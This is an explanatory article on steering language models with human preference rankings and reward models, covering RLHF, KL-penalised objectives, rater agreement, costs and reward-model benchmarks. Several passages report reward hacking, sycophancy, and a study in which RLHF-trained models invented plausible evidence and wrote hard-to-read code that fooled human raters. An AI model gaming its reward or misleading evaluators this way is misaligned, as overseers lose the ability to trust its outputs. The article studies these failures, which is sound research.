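# Steering AI outputs with reward models and human preferences, and how cheaper signals compare

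## What steering by ranked outputs means

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material with some randomness. A language model, the kind behind a chatbot, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For any given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over every answer it could give, and asking the same question ten times can produce ten answers of quite different quality.

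Steering by ranked outputs is a family of methods for making a language model produce good answers more often. People compare several outputs for the same prompt, or a second model trained on their judgements scores the outputs in their place, and developers then make high-ranking outputs more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the language model's internal parameters so that its outputs score well on the second model. OpenAI named RLHF as the training method when it announced ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as one of several stages in training such systems today.

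The modern form of the idea developed in robotics and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and asked which clip was better. With 900 such questions, answered in under an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which there is no obvious formula for success. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text using GPT-2, an early language model, with a penalty to keep the retrained model close to the original. Raters preferred the retrained model's story continuations to the original's 86 to 88% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) followed the same steps for summaries of Reddit posts: it collected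 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the language model against the reward model's score. These steps could be repeated if needed.

### Why people rank instead of writing rules

Most of what people want from a model is hard to write down as a rule. For a robot that scrambles eggs, the formula for success would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a rough formula often produces a robot that satisfies it without doing what anyone wanted. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) make the same point about text in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, where they note that nobody has a good formula for helpfulness or summary quality.

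The alternative to ranking outputs is to train the model to imitate perfect examples, but nobody can produce these for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human's. Text is less of a problem because people can write model answers, at a price. Still, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct answer to copy, and that comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct poem to check the results against, but a reader can pick a favourite in half a minute. Two readers may well pick different ones.

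A comparison is one judgement that output A is better than output B for the same prompt. Asking for comparisons works better than asking for marks out of ten. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues both found that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores.

People cannot compare enough outputs for retraining. Ziegler and colleagues used two million generated texts in their retraining, and for the story continuations they had 5,000 human judgments. A reward model is trained on the human comparisons and can then give any output a single score. It is fitted so that the difference between two scores predicts which output a rater would pick.

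*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, the score that the method optimises, from the true reward, the quality that the score is meant to represent. Nobody can observe the true reward directly outside an experiment, but researchers running one can choose a measurable substitute, such as a known correct answer or a larger reward model. Ziegler and colleagues used the score from an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews. They trained a reward model on the classifier's answers to comparison questions, in place of human answers, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 answers gave results nearly as good as optimising the classifier's score itself.

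The proxy reward can also diverge from the true reward. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long volleys. Raising a proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

### How far the model has moved

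The base model is the model that someone wants to steer, as it stands before steering. (Many papers call it the reference model, and it is usually one that its developers have already trained to follow instructions.) Since the reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those it has seen, it helps to measure how far the steered model has moved from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model's distribution over outputs $y$ and $\pi$ for the steered one:

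$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and steering raises "yes" to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the base model instead says "yes" only 1% of the time and steering raises that to 41%, the shift is still 40 percentage points, but the divergence is 1.22 nats, more than three times as much. The divergence is large when steering makes a model do what it hardly ever did before, and infinite when steering makes it do something to which the base model gave zero probability.

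Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a distance of 10 nats from the base model when they steered story continuations towards positive sentiment. At that distance, a typical output of the steered model is roughly 22,000 times as probable as it was under the base model, which averages to a factor of about one and a half for each of the continuation's 24 tokens.

### The objective and its solution

Most methods in this field pursue, exactly or roughly, the same objective. For a given prompt, find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

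$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of moving. With a large $\beta$ the model stays near its starting point, and with a small one it chases reward.

Without the penalty, the best policy would be to return the single highest-scoring output every time, and with an imperfect reward model that output may well be an oddity that the model overrates. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty preserves some variety. In their style experiments, they asked raters to judge style alone and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

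The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the base model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total $Z$ so that the results sum to one. The proof, which Lambert goes through line by line, is short. Writing the KL divergence out as an average turns the objective into the average of $r(y)-\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over outputs of the steered model. Absorbing the reward into the logarithm and rearranging gives

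$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

For example, suppose the base model produces three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to $Z$ = 2.154. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the β = 1 column below.

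| Output | Reward | Base model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 54% | 28% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 33% | 38% | 5.2% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 13% | 34% | 94.6% |
| KL from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

At β = 1, output B is slightly more likely than C despite its lower score, because the base model was three times as likely to produce it. Expected reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 with a penalty of 0.30 nats, for a net value of 0.77. Returning C every time would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for a net value of −0.30, which is worse than leaving the base model alone. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing in the table, since the extra factor cancels in the division. This is convenient because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

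For real text, $Z$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible output. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ different continuations of 24 tokens, and each would need a score from the reward model. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues instead drew many continuations from the base model and reweighted them. This worked when $\pi^*$ was close to $\pi_0$. When $\pi^*$ was further away, it required too many samples, because the outputs with most of the weight in $\pi^*$ almost never appear in a sample from $\pi_0$.

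### Where a ranking can act

Practical methods therefore approximate the reweighting, and they differ mainly in when the ranking enters.

Best-of-n sampling applies the reward after the outputs are complete. It draws n outputs from the base model, which stays unchanged, and returns the one with the highest reward score. In the example above, best-of-4 and the exact solution at β = 1 would both return C about 34% of the time, but best-of-4 would return A 13% of the time, compared with 28% for the exact solution.

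Guided decoding uses the reward to choose each token or segment while the model is still writing. The exact version would multiply the base model's probability for each candidate token by the average of exp(reward/β) over every possible continuation. Because the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length, Khalaf and colleagues call this calculation prohibitive even for a single token. Any workable method therefore has to estimate how an unfinished text will turn out.

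Developers can also use the ranking in training, changing the model's parameters so that it produces high-ranking outputs by itself. RLHF does this by trial and error, using the reward model to score outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward of an output as β times the logarithm of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$, plus a term containing $Z$. Subtracting the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt cancels the intractable $Z$.

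### Strong supervision and weaker signals

All of this works with any score whatever. Whether the steered model gets better depends on where the score comes from.

Strong supervision means whole outputs ranked by human raters, or by a reward model trained on such rankings. It is slow and expensive to collect. A weaker signal is any indication of quality that is cheaper, less direct or less reliable. Examples include the verdict of an AI judge (a language model that evaluates outputs), labels from a smaller model, a user's click, an automatic check, or the difference between what a model writes under two contrasting prompts. Signals can be weak in several ways, which call for different remedies.

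A noisy signal contains random errors. When Ziegler and colleagues answered their own questions, which involved picking the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out, so collecting more comparisons helps.

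Bias is worse than random error, because biased errors all lean the same way and more comparisons only reinforce them in the reward model. The usual formula linking scores to choices allows for random errors, and *B-Pref* (2021), which introduces benchmark tasks for learning from preferences, warns that not knowing a rater's systematic bias can lead to poor inferences about what the rater prefers.

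In the summarisation experiment of Ziegler and colleagues, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Copying is also quick to check for, so some labellers probably used it as a shortcut to judge accuracy. The copied summaries were accurate in 26 of 30 Reddit cases and 29 of 30 news cases, far more often than those from the paraphrasing models, but they weren't the kind of summary the experimenters wanted.

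A narrow signal can be accurate about the little it covers. One prompt in Lambert's textbook asks for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters without error, but they can't judge whether the poem is good. Rule-based checks are much more useful in mathematics and programming, but Sun and van der Schaar note that most tasks have no such rule. The remedy for a narrow signal is a second one that covers what the first leaves out.

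Human raters can have all of these faults, and they are also a weak signal on tasks they cannot judge. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on real human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. The same algorithm came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning when the comparisons were computed from the game's score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be because short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. A rater who can't follow what happened will either guess or rely on some visible cue, and the reward model then learns the cue. Something similar could happen with long proofs or large programs, where it is much easier to tell which of two looks better than which is right. Asking the same raters to evaluate the finished model won't expose the problem. Ziegler and colleagues call such a test "perilous", because it shows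 that the model suits its raters but not whether they were judging the right thing.

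## Collecting rankings from people

The choice of prompts limits what a reward model can learn, so developers try to use questions that people really ask. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA collected. The prompts come from two collections of real chatbot conversations, sampled to balance topic and difficulty or to balance language. Raters had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so a reward model trained only on this dataset is trained on no human judgements about such questions.

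Lambert advises taking the outputs to be compared from the model about to be steered or a close relative, because models differ in their writing habits and comparisons of one model's text carry over imperfectly to another's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* mixed summaries from the current model, its starting version, several baselines and the people who wrote the posts. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and always paired outputs from two different ones. This gives variety, but the texts quickly become outdated. The preferred answer in a pair may also be bad, since it only has to be better than the other one.

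Under HelpSteer3's several pages of instructions, raters first score each response on five scales, including correctness and clarity. Then they choose the better response, say whether it is slightly better, better or much better, and justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. They may search the web but may not use a language model. Overall helpfulness counts most, followed by correctness and then clarity. One worked example concerns the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should be ranked above one that names England but gets the date and city right, because the user asked who won.

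### Raters and quality control

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set the pattern for managing raters. In the earlier study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters and researchers had wanted different things from a summary. The new team hired raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies. They trained every rater, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and kept checking raters' choices against their own. They also stopped collecting judgements while the model was training and sent out large batches instead. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points), about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73% ± 4 points), so there was little left for better training to fix.

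HelpSteer3 is far larger, with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and three to five judging each pair. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience as a software engineer for programming questions, and fluency in the language for the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighting penalises a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" more than one between a slight preference for A and a slight preference for B.

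That figure describes the data after cleaning. For each pair, the team kept the three scores closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. For an earlier dataset from the same group, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* a kappa of 0.489 for the raw judgements. Cleaning raised it to 0.843, and removing pairs with an average preference of about zero raised it to 0.878. Keeping the closest three of five scores would increase agreement even among raters who answered at random, so 0.89 is a poor guide to how often two people will agree on a new pair.

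Other teams use hidden tests to check their raters. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a dataset of 64,390 video pairs. Five professional raters first scored trial batches of 200 pairs and discussed their disagreements until agreement levelled off. The team then mixed in hidden test pairs, 5% of the total, and discarded the work of anyone who failed them.

The choice of labelling company may also affect rankings. In HelpSteer3, raters at one company mostly chose "better" for one of the two responses, while raters at a second company, which handled the multilingual part, mostly hedged. Wang and colleagues suspect the two groups were trained differently, though the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Outsiders can rarely examine such effects in commercial models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among raters, cites evidence that major developers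 virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### Choices, rankings and ratings

Raters can choose between two outputs, rank several, or give each one a number. Ranking four outputs yields six comparisons, and the rater reads four texts instead of the twelve needed to judge six pairs separately. But the six comparisons are not independent, and misreading one output can make three of them wrong. Ratings make it possible to compare any two rated outputs for a prompt later, and the gap between the two numbers shows roughly how much better one is.

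The scores people give answers don't always match their choices between them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. In 500 comparisons by people, the choice contradicted the scores 58% of the time. Raters tended to give higher scores to answers dense with information, but to favour accuracy when they saw two answers side by side.

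The 58% overstates the conflict, because a pair also counts as inconsistent when one format produces a tie and the other a winner. Ties are common in ratings because about 80% of the answers scored above 4. People also disagreed within a single format. When a fourth rater judged the same pairs as three others, the fourth matched their majority only 62.7% of the time, even counting half a match when only one side said "equal".

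In HelpSteer2, the same people rated both answers and then chose between them, and the two formats matched much better. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. Choices still added information, since people showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each format and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known better answers. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained on choices alone scored 92.7. Training first on ratings and then on choices gave 93.7. On a test of this size, differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

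The feedback format matters more for evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices between pairs of outputs and another on its ratings, then used each model to pick the best of several outputs. When people judged the results by choosing between pairs, the model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A team that trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate its progress.

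On this evidence, pairwise choices are a sensible default, and ratings are worth adding when the same person can give both in one sitting.

Collecting rankings also requires a rule for ties. The HelpSteer2 team offered no "equally good" option, hoping that raters would look harder at small differences, but 22% of pairs still averaged out to no preference, and the team left them out of training. Allowing ties records close calls more accurately, but the usual way of training a reward model can't learn from them, and Bansal and colleagues discarded theirs. In HelpSteer3, raters who considered two answers tied had to mark the shorter one as slightly better.

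### How many labels are enough

Raters choosing between two outputs commonly agree 60 to 75% of the time. To see what this implies, suppose that every rater independently picks the better output with probability $p$, where "better" means the one that most raters would pick if there were enough of them. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)$$

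Agreement of 60% means that a single rater is right 72% of the time. The table shows how often a majority vote is right.

| Two raters agree | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 87% | 90% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

To get 95% of labels right, a team would need five raters per pair at 75% agreement and thirteen at 60%.

A reward model can be trained on labels that are sometimes wrong, but noisier labels mean more of them are needed. If each label is correct with probability $p$, noise multiplies the measured preference for a good feature by $2p-1$, and detecting a small preference takes $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many labels as perfect raters would need. If raters make errors independently, this equals $1/(2a-1)$, where $a$ is the rate at which two raters agree. That is twice as many labels at 75% agreement and five times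 as many at 60%.

By the same measure, at 60% agreement, five pairs labelled once each are worth nearly twice as much as one pair labelled five times and settled by majority. Repeat labels are more useful for test sets and for finding careless raters. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotion in video, partly follows this division. One of its training sets has 2,096 pairs with a single label each. For the test set, three raters judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the organisers kept only the 380 on which the raters agreed, which leaves out the hard cases.

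Raters are less consistent when two outputs are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same output 68% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, not far above the 50% expected by chance. So part of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

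Raters sometimes disagree because their tastes really differ. A majority vote then hides the minority's view, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the majority's. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues for choosing raters who reflect the intended users and for releasing each person's labels, so that a reward model can represent the disagreement instead of averaging it out.

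### What a comparison costs

Lambert says one human comparison costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid a little over a cent per comparison using GPT-3.5. A smaller contract with a labelling company might cost about $500,000, in Lambert's example, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. At $1 to $10 per comparison, that contract would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons, and the buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

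Expert raters cost more, and specialists in mathematics and programming are scarce enough that buyers must book their work weeks ahead. Longer items also cost more because they take longer to read. The average HelpSteer3 item has 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, so a rater reads roughly a thousand words before checking any facts. Collecting several labels per pair raises the cost further. Three raters for each of the 40,476 pairs would make over 121,000 judgements, costing about $120,000 to $1.2 million at $1 to $10 each.

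People are too slow to rank every output while a model is training or answering users. At three minutes per text, ranking the two million texts in Ziegler and colleagues' retraining run would take one person 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Picking the best of 16 answers to a user's question takes 15 pairwise comparisons, which would keep the user waiting for 45 minutes, while a reward model can score all 16 in seconds.

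### Errors that lean one way

The best-known bias that raters share is a preference for longer answers, which is hard to separate from a preference for quality because longer answers often contain more. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but its models still learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the share of comparisons in which people preferred the largest model's summaries to the original ones by about 5 points, to around 65%, so length explained part of the gain but not most of it. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers their raters preferred and those they rejected. The bias evidently depends on the task and the instructions, and one simple way to counter it is the HelpSteer3 rule of favouring the shorter answer in a tie.

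A confident tone is more dangerous, because raters who have no time to check an answer may mistake confidence for accuracy. Raters also favour answers that agree with them, and a model that learns to give such answers is called sycophantic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or wordy.

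Lambert considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which instructions to raters often don't cover. One proposal is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers. A stranger has less reason to reward an answer for flattering the writer, but may still do so if they share the writer's opinion. Using a second person also makes long conversations harder to collect, because the writer has to wait for each verdict before continuing.

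### Training on what raters approve

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, another small model wrote programs.

For the reading task, they trained against two reward models. One was fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and the other to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the quick checks their raters ran.

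They then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programs. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes and could earn up to $9. The outputs' correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the human judgements of them did change.

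| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the raters hadn't become lazy. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests raters thought to write.

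Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reading model had seen only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. In 86 to 88% of cases, this was too little to determine the answer. The reward models had not seen the passage at all, so the model could learn to sound correct but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

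They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Full passages therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, but the cuts alone don't explain why accuracy originally fell.

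Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who don't have time to check a long text. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, since a person reading 250 words a minute gets through about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. A developer who wants correct answers also has good reason to show the reward model the whole text.

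The human results are still evidence that training against a reward that cannot check the facts can make wrong answers more persuasive, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so their work does not show how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. They found that cuts affected about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, so the cuts are less likely to explain the whole effect there.

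## Training a reward model and testing it before use

The formula that usually links a reward model's scores to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength and takes A's chance of beating B to be A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can produce negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the reward model's score $r$ stands for the logarithm of the strength. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second form:

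$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns the sum into a loss, which should be as small as possible. When a rater preferred output $y_w$ to output $y_l$, that comparison adds

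$$\ln\left(1+e^{-(r(y_w)-r(y_l))}\right)$$

Suppose the preferred output scores 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the rater had picked the other output, the predicted probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the chosen output's score relative to the other's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Comparisons that the model gets badly wrong therefore have the largest gradients, and some of those comparisons are mislabelled.

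The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 1.2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 0.4 on another, and no fixed score means "good enough". A larger gap means a more confident prediction of the rater's choice: 83% for a gap of 1.6, compared with 69% for a gap of 0.8.

When each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.37 at a gap of 0.8 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. A model that can memorise its training pairs therefore becomes almost certain about all of them, even where seven raters in ten would prefer A and the right gap is only 0.85. The common precaution is to go through the data only once. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2* and found that a second pass sometimes helped, while a third brought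 little. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) add a penalty on certainty instead. Their reward model reads a few sample comparisons before it scores anything, so users can change its criteria without retraining it. With the penalty at full strength, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 67% after one sample and 94% after 16.

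### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace its last layer, which computes token probabilities, with one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Only the new layer starts with random weights.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model preferred variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models and 54 such questions, Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships.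 The originalLlama and Gemma language models showed the same difference in their token probabilities.

To see whether more data would remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical settings. The gap shrank for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3 contains, and even that many did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the effect on full-length answers may be smaller or larger, but training on comparisons evidently doesn't overwrite everything the starting model had learned.

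Reward models also inherit skills from the models they are built on. Malik and colleagues used the same comparisons to train reward models from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the pretrained version scored 64.9 on their benchmark, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. On mathematics, a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat one built on a Llama model ten times its size. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A developer who compares a chatbot with its rivals using a reward model that shares the chatbot's base model may therefore overrate the chatbot.

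### Scores and written judgements

A scalar reward model reads the prompt and the output and returns a number in one pass. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving a verdict or a score. It can work through a calculation before judging the answer, and its user can change the criteria by editing a prompt, but it has to generate text for every judgement. Its scores can also be too coarse to help choose between answers. When Malik and colleagues asked chat models to rate four answers from 1 to 10, the models often gave several answers the same rating.

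Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, had the best overall score in the 2025 results, 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model, scored 79.5 overall as a judge but did far better in mathematics, with 89.8 against Skywork's 77.6. Written reasoning probably helps most on problems that need to be worked out.

A reward model that writes out its verdict can pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) compares these generative reward models on HelpSteer3 data, where they all pick the right answer 73 to 76% of the time. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the language models trained on their verdicts, while a score that also checks the reasoning correlated at 0.95. A weak correlation is likely when accuracies vary so little. The 0.95 is probably an overestimate, because the comparison includes models that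 the same team designed to reason well.

Some scalar models return several scores, such as one for correctness and another for wordiness, to try to keep the two apart. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward clearly separated right answers from wrong ones on safety questions, but not in mathematics or programming. A model fine-tuned with DPO can also score outputs, using the reward implied by its probabilities. Across four training datasets, DPO models scored 57.5 to 62.1% on RM-Bench, and ordinary scalar models scored 52.2 to 60.1%. The DPO models fell to between 44.6 and 54.4% without the original model to compare against.

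### Held-out comparisons and early benchmarks

The simplest test is to set aside some comparisons before training and then measure the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of those comparisons where it scores the preferred output higher. The comparisons should be split by prompt, since otherwise the test may include answers to prompts the model saw in training.

Single raters pick the better output perhaps 72 to 85% of the time, as estimated earlier, so even a flawless reward model would match their labels no more often than that. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena. Athene-RM-70B, one of the strongest scalar models at the time, matched 66.6% of the votes that weren't ties, and a panel of AI judges matched 68.6%.

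A held-out test also has the same faults as the training data. If raters liked long answers, a reward model that rewards length will pass. Benchmarks are meant to avoid this by using pairs in which the better answer is known by some means other than rater preference. The original RewardBench, from 2024, is now too easy to separate good reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists 8-billion-parameter models that average above 93% on it.

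RM-Bench made the task harder by having one model, GPT-4o, write both the right and the wrong answer, so that they differ by little more than a small error. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66.

Liu and colleagues wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The reward model with the best overall RM-Bench score chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, but only 46.6% of the time when the wrong answer did. Random guessing would give 50%. In mathematics, the lower figure fell to 28.4%, so a developer using the model there would often have rewarded presentation rather than correctness.

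### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 (2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% come from previously unreleased, real chatbot conversations, which reduces the risk that reward models were trained on them. In five of the domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The second-to-last column below gives the median score of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list.

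| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Subtle factual errors | 76.2 | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaks a rule such as "no letter u" | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | 70.5 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies when it should refuse | 92.2 | 96.9 |
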